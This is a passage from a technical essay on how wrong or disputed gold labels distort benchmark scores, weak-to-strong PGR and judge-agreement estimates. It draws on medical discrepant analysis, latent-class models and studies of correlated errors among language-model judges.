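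That comparison could only raise scores, because it still accepted the old labels. Another comparison also withdrew credit for classes that weren't in the photo. The same model then gained credit on 26% of its former errors and lost it on 13% of its former successes, but its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Correcting many wrong labels can therefore leave a model's score almost unchanged when the gains and losses offset each other, and they may not offset each other for another model.

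### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Correcting benchmarks has removed a large share of language models' apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that the average number of errors often fell by more than half after its revisions. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, about 75% of the models' errors were on badly written or mislabeled questions.

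In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to examine seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. They flagged an item if stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer. This picked out 874 of 19,164 items, or 5%. The share was below 1% on several sets of mathematics questions and 32% on one set of chat replies. One official answer, about business etiquette in Japan, was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

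Another language model checked the labels and rated 81% of the flagged items as wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But about 18,300 items were unflagged, so that 3% comes to about 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. The flags are a good guide to where errors are likely, but their number is a poor estimate of *g*.

Error rates are much higher in text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a system translates a question into the database language SQL. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found mistakes in 52.8% of the examples in one benchmark and 62.8% of those they could check in another. In one example, the annotators took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten.

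They then drew 100 examples at random from the larger set behind the first benchmark, corrected 48 of them, and tested 16 systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Another fell from second to eleventh. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means identical orders, as with Kendall's tau.

Each of the 100 examples is worth a full point, so chance could have moved closely matched systems by several places. The corrections also reworded 19 questions, so some systems gained or lost points because they were answering a different question. The cause is clearer in a few cases. On 12 examples where only the official query had changed, CHESS went from wrong to right. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, and two of those points were for answers that the old key had marked correct because the annotators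 had left out the same keyword when counting distinct items.

Rankings changed much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Model scores rose by about 8 to 12 points on the full set and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, which implies that those questions were about a quarter of the total.

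The seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give full results kept the same order on the full set, except that a tie broke, but the gaps between them changed. In the table, three of the models stand in for supervisor, student and ceiling. Although none of them trained another, the ratio has the same form as PGR.

| | Grok 4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
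| Original key | 19.9% | 24.9% | 33.4% | 0.37 |
| Revised key | 29.0% | 36.4% | 43.3% | 0.52 |

The gains in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table and would make the second ratio 0.46. With either set of gains, the ratio changed considerably without any change in rank. So a high tau between two keys, which search researchers accept as evidence that a test collection is reliable, is not enough to show that PGR is reliable.

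The revised key may also contain errors. Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help find and repair bad questions, although experts made the final decisions. If the models share a misconception, the revision could favor it.

### When the gold label is a preference

In reward modeling, the gold labels are people's preferences, and what counts as a wrong label depends on the task. Only slips count as errors if the task is to predict what these labelers choose. If it is to identify the better reply, a label is also wrong whenever the labeler preferred a confident but wrong answer to a correct one.

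Suppose the supervisor identifies the better reply with a true accuracy of 0.65, the student with 0.70 and the ceiling with 0.75, so the true PGR is 0.50. Labelers chose the worse reply in 15% of pairs, often because it was longer. The ceiling learned this habit from their choices and repeats 70% of these errors, while the supervisor repeats 50% and the student 40%. Scored against the labels, the accuracies become 0.65, 0.67 and 0.81, so the measured PGR is 0.02/0.16 = 0.13. This example is invented, so it doesn't explain why PGR on this task was only about 10% in the OpenAI study, but it shows that PGR on preferences could be low because the student repeats few of the labelers' errors, even if it judges replies well.

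*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives some idea of the real error rates by auditing the test set of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. An algorithm flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed 191 errors. When two other language models also judged, all three agreed on only 38. The flagged pairs were wrong only about 1.7 times as often as random ones, which suggests that many errors remained among the unflagged pairs.

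Three smaller models contradicted the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, so their *r* was about 0.2. One of them, Gemma, comes from the same developer as Gemini and might share its preferences, but the rate was similar when either of the other judges decided what counted as an error.

Not every model has such a low *r*. On the preference items that Land and Bikel flagged, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the official answer 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. The labels may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but Land and Bikel could not tell which. If this model were the ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment, its score would be much too high.

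The 38% is probably lower than it would be for all wrong labels, because the method flags items on which strong models contradict the key and is more likely to miss errors that the models share with it. The same caution applies to a very low *r* in any audit that starts from disagreements. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where the task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has, 211 items were relabeled, and GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 and lost it on 5. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 had not memorized the old answers to those items, but it doesn't show its error rate on items whose wrong labels the relabeling missed.

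### Reporting PGR when the key may be wrong

The most useful step is to relabel a random sample of the test items, with assessors who see neither the old labels nor the models' answers. The sample has to include items on which every model agrees with the key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, instead drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. This found many errors efficiently, but according to the paper, the overall error rate is still unknown and only a random audit would establish it.

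Relabeling a random sample of items gives estimates of *g* and of each model's *r*, if the new labels are better than the old ones. The sample may need to be large. In the example where PGR fell to 0.35, wrong labels widened the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling by 6 points. With 400 relabeled items, the estimate of this increase would have a standard error of about 2 points, if the two models' errors on the mislabeled items are unrelated.

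Researchers can also report PGR under several answer keys, such as the original labels, the corrected labels, and the corrected labels without arguable items. For tasks that depend on judgment, they can add a second assessor's labels. If PGR is 0.7 under one assessor's labels and 0.4 under another's, an average would hide that the student follows one assessor's standard better than the other's.

If relabeling is too expensive, a rough estimate of *g* still gives a range. With capital letters for the measured scores,

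true PGR = [(*S* − *W*) − 2*g*(r_s − r_w)] / [(*C* − *W*) − 2*g*(r_c − r_w)]

Suppose the measured scores are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, so PGR is 0.50, and each *r* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The true PGR lies between 0.35 and 0.65 if 5% of the gold labels are wrong, and between 0.20 and 0.80 if 10% are wrong. A paper that reports an improvement from 0.50 to 0.60 on such a task needs evidence that the new method hasn't simply changed r_s.

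A small gap between supervisor and ceiling makes these distortions worse, because PGR divides any error in the student's score by that gap. In one result in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the gap was about 21 points, and an uncertainty of 0.009 in the student's accuracy became 0.042 in PGR. With a gap of 5 points, the same uncertainty would have become 0.18.

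In one of Burns and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the gap was 7.1 points and the student scored 4.1 points higher than AlexNet, for a PGR of 0.58. If wrong labels had made the ceiling's score 2 points too high, the corrected PGR would be 0.80, and if they had made it 2 points too low, 0.45. When the gap is this small, giving the three scores and the student's gain in percentage points is safer. Wrong gold labels can still distort that gain, by 2*g*(r_s − r_w), but the distortion isn't magnified by dividing by a small gap.

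## Adjudicating disagreements and estimating accuracy without a trusted key

When evaluators relabel a random sample, they spend most of their effort on items where the model and the labeler already agree. To avoid this, they often send only the disputed items to an adjudicator and count the rest as correct, which makes both the model and the labeler look more accurate than they are.

### Errors the adjudicator never sees

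Suppose a labeler and a model each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items wrong, so both are 90% accurate. If both are wrong on the same item, they agree, so the item never reaches the adjudicator. The table assumes that the adjudicator is always right.

| Items both get wrong | Disputed items | Errors found in each | Apparent accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 90 | 91% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 95% |
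| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In general,

apparent accuracy = true accuracy + share of items both get wrong

If the errors were independent, we would expect 10 joint errors. The more errors the two share, the better both of them look.

Joint errors raise both scores equally, so their difference is still correct. PGR is also correct if a perfect adjudicator judges every item on which the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling don't all agree, because the remaining items add the same amount to all three scores. Judging the disputed items is therefore enough to compare models, but not to determine how accurate any of them is.

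Even the comparison depends on the adjudicator's skill, which can't be inferred from the apparent accuracies. In the first row, an adjudicator who tossed a coin would side with each party about 90 times, and both would again score 91%, even if the model had been right on 150 of the 180 disputed items.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued about this shortcut in the 1990s under the name "discrepant analysis". *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes the problem it was meant to solve. If a new test is more sensitive than the reference test, infections that only the new test detects will count as false positives. Researchers therefore tested the disputed specimens again and reclassified people as infected if the further tests confirmed the new test's result.

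Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that discrepant analysis overstated the accuracy of new DNA tests for chlamydia, even if a perfect test resolved the disagreements. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, confirmed that the bias usually favors the new test and found that its size is predictable.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against the practice in 2007. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an older one disagree on nine people, and a perfect test settles those nine cases. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive on the new test, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

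| New test | True value | After settling disputes only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44/51 = 86.3% | 45/46 = 97.8% |
| Specificity | 168/169 = 99.4% | 174/174 = 100% |
| Correct results overall | 212/220 = 96.4% | 219/220 = 99.5% |

Both tests had missed the same six people with the condition. Six is a small share of the 220 people tested but a large share of the 51 who had the condition, so sensitivity is off by much more than overall accuracy. Recall has the same weakness when relevant documents are rare and the assessor and the system miss the same ones.

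Counting only the disputes also exaggerates the new test's advantage. The perfect test agreed with the new test on eight of the nine, which suggests that the older test makes eight times as many errors. But when the errors they share are included, the older test made 15 and the new one 8. The FDA concludes that researchers need to check at least some of the agreed results too, and that the deciding test must be the best available standard. It adds that settling disputes can only raise the apparent agreement, even if they are settled by flipping a coin.

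Researchers still differ in how they handle conflicting test results. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) used DNA sequencing to resolve conflicting results from two tests, then reported 100% sensitivity for one of the tests in detecting chlamydia in urine. Infections that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) ran a third test on 86 conflicting results. The third test agreed with the new system on 55 and with the comparison test on 31, but the study didn't reclassify any of them because the third test could also be wrong.

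The appeals in the 2009 Legal Track had the same weakness, since errors that a team shared with the first-pass reviewer stayed in the key. This partly supports critics who said the appeals favored the teams. A failed appeal also left the key unchanged, so appealing could raise a team's score but not lower it. Still, most successful appeals seem to have corrected real mistakes.

### A sounder procedure

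A better procedure also samples the agreed items and keeps the adjudicator from knowing which items are in dispute.

1. Sort the items by their pattern of labels. With yes-or-no labels there are four groups: both say yes, both say no, only the labeler says yes, and only the model says yes.
2. Draw a random sample from every group and record each item's chance of selection. The disputed groups can have a higher chance.
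3. Shuffle the sample. Give the adjudicator the items and the written standard, but not the labels or any sign of who gave them.
4. Allow "arguable" as a verdict.
5. Weight each verdict by one divided by the item's chance of selection.
6. Have the adjudicator judge some of the items again later, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

In the example with 50 joint errors, the adjudicator could judge all 100 disputed items and a random 180 of the 900 agreed ones. Each sampled agreed item counts five times. The adjudicator should find about 10 errors among the 180, representing 50 in the whole set. Adding the 50 disputed items the model got right, its estimated accuracy is (50 + 5 × 170)/1,000 = 90%. This takes 280 judgments instead of 1,000, and the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

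Cormack and Grossman used this kind of weighting for the Kaine emails. For each of the archivist's three decisions, they drew 200 emails from each of four groups. The weights had to account for emails that belonged to several groups and so had more than one chance of selection. An email with a 20% chance through one group and a separate 10% chance through another has a total chance of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

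A small sample can test a specific complaint about a key. At TREC 2016, the team behind the third-placed entry suspected that its score was low because the official assessors had reviewed only 59% of its top results, compared with 88% for each of the other two entries. The key counted unreviewed documents as not relevant. Grossman and colleagues had one member of their group judge 340 of the entry's documents blind, half of them reviewed and half not. He found 79% of the reviewed documents relevant, but only 10% of the unreviewed ones. The key had missed some relevant documents, but probably not enough to explain the low score.

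Evaluators should keep arguable verdicts in the results. The FDA warns that discarding unclear test results biases the estimates, and suggests counting them first as positive and then as negative. Evaluators can likewise count arguable items first for the model and then for the labeler. Suppose the adjudicator reviews 100 disputes out of 1,000 items and finds the model right on 50, the labeler right on 20, and 30 arguable. The model's lead in accuracy is then between 0 points, if all the arguable items count for the labeler, and 6 points, if they all count for the model.

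The repeated judgments in step 6 matter because an adjudicator's slips among the agreed items carry a lot of weight. Suppose the adjudicator above errs at random on 5% of items. Among the 180 agreed items, this produces about 18 apparent errors instead of 10, and the model's estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If *e* is the adjudicator's error rate, the correction is

true share of errors = (observed share − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)

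which gives (0.10 − 0.05)/0.90 = 5.6%, or 50 of the 900 agreed items. An adjudicator with this error rate would repeat about 90.5% of the earlier verdicts, so the rate of repetition gives an estimate of *e*. But it reveals only random errors. An adjudicator who consistently misreads the standard will repeat the same wrong verdicts and appear reliable.

### An independent judge at TREC 2024

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, by Nandan Thakur and colleagues, reports a large comparison in which an independent judge rechecked only the disputed items. The track tested systems that search for documents and write an answer with citations. For each sentence of an answer, NIST's judges and GPT-4o looked only at the first passage it cited and decided whether that passage supported it fully, partly or not at all.

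On 22 topics, the NIST judges worked from scratch and gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement was 72%. The topics differed, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase, but the increase is a good reason to hide existing labels from an adjudicator.

Thakur and colleagues then drew up to 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in total, and had another person judge them from scratch.

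| How the NIST judges had worked | Independent judge matched GPT-4o | Matched NIST judge | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| With GPT-4o's label in view | 52% | 37% | 11% |

The independent judge clearly sided with GPT-4o more often than with the NIST judges. This might reflect the judge's leniency as well as GPT-4o's accuracy, since the judge chose "full support" for half of the pairs, while the NIST judges had chosen "no support" for 47%. GPT-4o generally gave higher labels than the NIST judges, so a lenient adjudicator would tend to side with it. Without a second round of judgments, we can't tell how stable the independent judge's verdicts were.

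If every agreed label were correct, and the sampled disputes were typical, GPT-4o's accuracy on the first 22 topics would be 56% + 0.51 × 44% = 78%, and the NIST judges' would be 70%. Both figures are probably too high, because nobody rechecked the agreed labels and some may be wrong. Thakur and colleagues suspect that people sometimes chose "full support" because they remembered a fact that wasn't in the passage. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and also leaned toward "full support". If both errors happened on the same item, the person and GPT-4o would have agreed on the wrong label, and this estimate would count it as correct.

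Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, also judged the disputed items. On those from the first 22 topics, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the NIST judges. Both models chose "partial support" for about half of the pairs, far more often than the independent judge did. They probably share a tendency to choose that label, so their agreement should not be counted as independent evidence that GPT-4o was right.

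### Estimating accuracy from three fallible judges

With three or more judges, one can estimate each judge's accuracy without a trusted adjudicator. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, review methods for doing this, called latent-class models because the true class of each item is hidden. The models' main assumption is that the judges' errors are conditionally independent.

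Let *p* be the share of items whose true answer is yes. Judge *i* says yes to a share c_i of those items and to a share f_i of the items whose true answer is no. Under conditional independence, the patterns of answers from three judges occur at rates such as

share (yes, yes, yes) = *p* c₁c₂c₃ + (1 − *p*) f₁f₂f₃

share (yes, yes, no) = *p* c₁c₂(1 − c₃) + (1 − *p*) f₁f₂(1 − f₃)

The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 1, so they give seven independent equations for the seven unknowns: *p*, three values of c_i and three of f_i.

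The idea is easier to follow if each judge is equally accurate on yes items and no items. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of two judges, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives

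(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

so 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8, and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, although nobody has looked up a single answer. There is also a mirror-image solution, in which the judges are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. The agreement rates fit both equally well, so we have to assume that the judges are mostly right.

Dawid and Skene (1979) provided a general method, which they applied to five anesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's, and uses these answers to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to estimate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to better judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

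Walter and Irwig analyze real data from three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 men. At least two radiologists saw it in 4.5% of the men. The model estimates that 5.4% actually had it and that the three radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. But even with 1,692 men, so few X-rays show the condition that the 5.4% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

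A labeler and a model are two judges, which gives three equations for five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980) solved this by using two groups with different shares of positive cases, such as two populations that take the same two tuberculosis tests. This gives six equations for six unknowns, but it assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful for relevance judgments. Cormack and Grossman point to research suggesting that assessors are less likely to accept a document when more of the documents they see are relevant.

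### How shared errors mislead the estimate

Conditional independence often fails, because some items are harder than others and judges with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. The next example applies the same equations to three judges, two of whom share errors. Judges A and B are each 80% accurate and are both wrong on 13% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Judge C is 90% accurate and makes errors independently of A and B. A and B agree on 86% of items, and each agrees with C on 74%.

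| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% |
| B | 80% | 92% |
| C | 90% | 78% |

The method treats the errors that A and B share as evidence that both are right, so C, the best judge, appears to be the worst. It would also estimate a majority vote's accuracy at 96%, but the actual figure is 86%, which is lower than C's alone. When A and B outvote C, C is right 62% of the time, but would be right only 36% of the time if A's and B's errors were independent.

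C could be a strong student, with A and B as two supervisors who share a misconception. The student would then look less accurate as it corrected more of the errors they share.

Walter and Irwig warned of this problem with human observers. In the X-ray study, the second radiologist appears less accurate than the other two, but they note that the results would also fit if the first and third shared errors. With four or more judges, the leftover equations can be used to test whether the model fits, but the test may miss real dependence. The FDA adds that models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different accuracy estimates. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions.

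### Correlated errors among language models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Using one model's answers as the key generally overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

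How often two models give the same wrong answer varies greatly between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where at least one of two models got a difficult science question wrong. Across its four example pairs, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of these cases. It is therefore not safe to assume a typical value for a new pair.

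Researchers often summarize dependence as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The Dawid–Skene method and weighting votes by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors.

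Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges based on five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

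The three leading models came from different companies, yet their errors were correlated about as strongly as those of judges A and B in the example above. Their majority vote was still the most accurate. A large effective number means that the judges' errors are less alike, not that the judges are accurate. However, a judge with different weaknesses may be more useful for checking a leading model's answers than another leading model. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's averaged only 0.07.

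Wrong gold labels can make these correlations look stronger than they are. Suppose 3% of the gold labels are wrong and two judges with independent errors each contradict the gold labels on 8% of items. When both contradict the gold label, both are usually right, but these cases count as shared errors, and the measured correlation is about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues checked for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they did this with the ten weaker judges, whose real errors would have outnumbered the apparent errors caused by wrong labels. Some of the 0.56 correlation among the leading models could therefore come from shared correct answers that were counted as errors.

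Kohli's study raises a similar question. Its gold labels are the majority choices of 100 people, and the sample deliberately includes many sentence pairs on which they disagreed. All nine models disagreed with the majority on 51 of 1,000 pairs, often answering "contradiction". The models may have misread those sentences or applied a stricter idea of what can be true at the same time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models that forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, even without a shared misconception, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But this affects human forecasters too, so the gap still suggests that the models are unusually alike.

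Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. A blind adjudicator could supply such a set by judging items the judges agreed on as well as those they disputed. The adjudicator should preferably be someone unlikely to make the same mistakes as the models.

### What agreement counts can rule out

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel has studied how much the counts of agreement and disagreement reveal when there are no trusted labels at all. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, solves the equations for three judges exactly. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, let D_ij be the covariance between the answers of judges *i* and *j*. Let *T* be the average, over all items, of the product of the three judges' deviations from their own average answers. Then

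*p* = ½ × (1 − *T*/√(4D₁₂D₁₃D₂₃ + *T*²))

For the three radiologists, this gives 5.4%, the same as Walter and Irwig's estimate.

In one experiment, three small neural networks predicted whether people in 20,000 US census records had a job. Corrada-Emmanuel trained them on different people and different facts about them, so their errors were almost independent. The rarer answer was correct for 2,000 records. The equations gave an estimate of 1,776, while the majority vote gave 3,583. The equations also identified three voting patterns in which the outvoted network was usually right. Following the equations would have mislabeled 1,720 records, compared with 3,003 for the majority vote.

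The improvement is smaller than it looks, because giving every record the more common answer would have mislabeled only 2,000. Finding networks with nearly independent errors also required searching through about 100 ways of dividing the facts. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the theory doesn't guarantee that such judges exist for a given task. Developers can't easily get nearly independent errors from large language models, because the models learn from much of the same text.

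The equations can also show that the independence assumption is false. The true *p* is a count of items divided by the total, so it must be rational. If the square root gives an irrational number, the judges' errors were not exactly independent on those items. A rational result doesn't prove independence, because correlated errors sometimes give one too. Even judges who work separately will usually share a few more or fewer errors than exact independence requires, so an irrational result doesn't show whether the dependence is large enough to matter.

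An impossible accuracy estimate is stronger evidence that the simple equations' assumptions fail. Suppose judge 1 agrees with each of two other judges on 85% of items, and they agree with each other on 70%. The equations give (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.7 × 0.7/0.4 = 1.225, which would make judge 1 about 105% accurate. Unless sampling error in the agreement rates explains this result, either the judges' errors are dependent or at least one judge is more accurate on one kind of item than on the other.

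Disagreement between two judges limits how accurate they can both be, whether or not their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no item with a definite answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If a model and a labeler disagree on 30% of such items, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. Agreement sets no such limit, because two judges can agree on every item and still share any number of errors.

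## Telling correction from drift

A person who searches for "is cdg airport in main paris" decides what would count as an answer. If they want the travel time into the city, no assessor or model can be right that they want something else. But the searcher can be wrong about whether a passage gives the travel time, for instance if they skimmed past the sentence that states it. A model that accepts this passage corrects the error, while one that rejects it because travelers ought to care more about the fare has drifted, however good the argument. The searcher might change the request after hearing that argument, but until then the model should judge passages against the original request.

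People who set problems likewise have authority over what is asked, but not over what the calculation gives. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished, research-level problems supplied by physicists. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a published paper although the problem specified different data, so its answer was wrong even if every later step was correct. On several other problems, GPT-6 Astra contradicted the physicists' answers and turned out to be right.

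### Hard cases

Many assessors judge on someone else's behalf. In the 2009 Legal Track, the senior lawyer decided what "responsive" meant, and the first-pass reviewers only applied her guidelines. If all the reviewers misread a guideline in the same way, a model that follows the guideline corrects their error, even though it contradicts every label on that point. For a bare query from a search log, the assessor guesses what an absent searcher wanted. If the model gives a different answer, there may be no way to find out which is right.

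A request can also rest on a false belief. Suppose someone searches for the right dose of an antibiotic to treat flu. A passage explaining that antibiotics don't work against flu doesn't answer the request, but it serves the person's purpose. Marking the passage relevant is drift if assessors are meant to judge by the request, and a correction if they are meant to judge by its purpose. In a conversation, a model could point out the mistake, but it can't do that with a yes-or-no label. Whoever writes the guidelines therefore has to specify which standard assessors should use.

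Correction is even harder to tell from drift when the labels are ethical. Suppose a supervisor labels a lie "wrong" because they missed a sentence saying that it protected someone from an attacker. If they would change the label after reading the sentence, a student that labels the lie "not wrong" has corrected them. Now suppose the supervisor read the story properly and considers the lie acceptable, but the student labels it "wrong". If the labels are meant to record what a group believes, the group's view decides the correct label and the student has drifted. If they are meant to record what is actually wrong, the group can be mistaken too, and the student might be right.

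On the second view, nobody has the authority that a searcher has, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the dispute. It seems safer to treat such departures as drift until the people responsible for the labels accept them on reflection. But this rule would also have held back moral views that most people once rejected and now accept.

One objection to distinguishing correction from drift is that people partly make a standard by applying it. Neither the request nor the guidelines in the Legal Track settled whether deleting a spare copy counts as destroying a document. When the senior lawyer ruled on an email about such a deletion, she was extending the rule as much as following it, and she reversed her ruling on a second look.

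The objection is right about cases like this one. If the standard doesn't cover a case, a student's answer can't be a correction, because there is no right answer yet. It isn't clearly drift either until someone with authority rules against it. Evaluators should count these cases as arguable. But the email that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively wasn't borderline, and Grossman and Cormack found few arguable documents among the reversals they read. The share of arguable documents is probably much larger with bare queries.

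### A judge who trained neither model

One way to test a student is to compare it and its supervisor with a judge who supplied labels to neither. If the student agrees with this judge more often than the supervisor does, the student is probably more accurate. The judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the supervisor, as long as the judge's errors are unrelated to the student's and the supervisor's.

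The earlier formula for measured accuracy applies here, with the judge's labels as the key and the judge's error rate *e* as the share of wrong labels. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student 85% and the judge only 75%. The judge then agrees with the supervisor on 65% of items and with the student on 67.5%. It still scores the student higher even though it is less accurate than both, but the gap is 2.5 points instead of the true 5.

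In general, the gap shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its original size, so the sample has to be about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as large. The table gives the number of items needed for the measured gap to be twice its standard error, assuming that the student and supervisor disagree on 15% of items.

| Judge's error rate | Measured gap | Test items needed | Disputed items among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 240 | 35 |
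| 10% | 4 points | 370 | 56 |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 960 | 143 |
| 40% | 1 point | 6,000 | 900 |

Since the judge only needs to label the disputed items, a mediocre judge is affordable, but one who is nearly guessing isn't.

The result is sensitive to errors the judge shares with the supervisor or the student. In the example, the student is right on two thirds of the disputed items. If the judge repeats 37.5% of the supervisor's errors on those items, instead of the 25% expected from independence, the student's measured lead disappears. A judge with the same training as the supervisor could easily do that, while a language model similar to the student could be biased in the student's favor.

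The judge must also apply the supervisor's standard. Parry and colleagues asked their annotators to write down the need they had imagined for each query. If a judge sides with the student on the dysarthria query, such notes show whether the judge and the supervisor imagined the same need. Without them, a student and a judge who both prefer a different reading of the query can be mistaken for a student correcting the supervisor's error and a judge confirming it.

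Even a clear win applies only to the overall result. In the example, one third of the student's departures are new mistakes, and the comparison doesn't show which ones.

### A second look by the supervisors

Supervisors can also judge the disputed items again, with more time and without seeing either earlier label. If they then agree with the student, they have confirmed the correction by their own standard, more directly than any outside judge could.

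When supervisors review their labels, they should also review items on which the student agreed with them. Suppose they change 40% of their labels on the disputed items. If they also change 35% of the others, their judgments are just unstable, and the 40% means little. If they change only 5% of the others, the student's disagreements have picked out the labels that supervisors are least likely to stand by.

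More time helps supervisors correct slips, but those who misunderstand a guideline or lack the necessary knowledge will probably give the same answer again. A student that judges more accurately than its supervisors could therefore fail this test. Supervisors' standards can also change between the two rounds, as the archivist's may have in his re-reviews.

Showing supervisors the student's reasons could help them see what they had missed, but it could also persuade them of something false. It is better to do this only after the blind round, and to include some equally polished arguments for the answer the student rejected. If supervisors accept both kinds equally often, their agreement is poor evidence that the student is right.

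The physicists' second look at their own answers produced unusually good evidence, although it was not blind. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the study's coordinators, as saying that Astra first scored in the "late eighties". When the researchers looked into the apparent mistakes, Astra's replies defended its original answers. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several of them, and Astra's score rose to 98%, or 49 of 50.

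Finding an error in one's own calculation is much better evidence of correction than a change of mind, because other physicists can confirm the error. That check also makes it less important that the experts knew Astra's answers. The experts' rechecked calculations settled each case, and Astra's answers only helped them find what to recheck, so Tabarrok goes too far in concluding that the AI's answers became the ground truth for testing the experts.

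Rechecking only apparent mistakes would miss any error that Astra and an expert shared. Shared errors are less likely with these problems than with yes-or-no labels, because unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number. They could still occur if Astra and the expert both took the same faulty formula from the literature.

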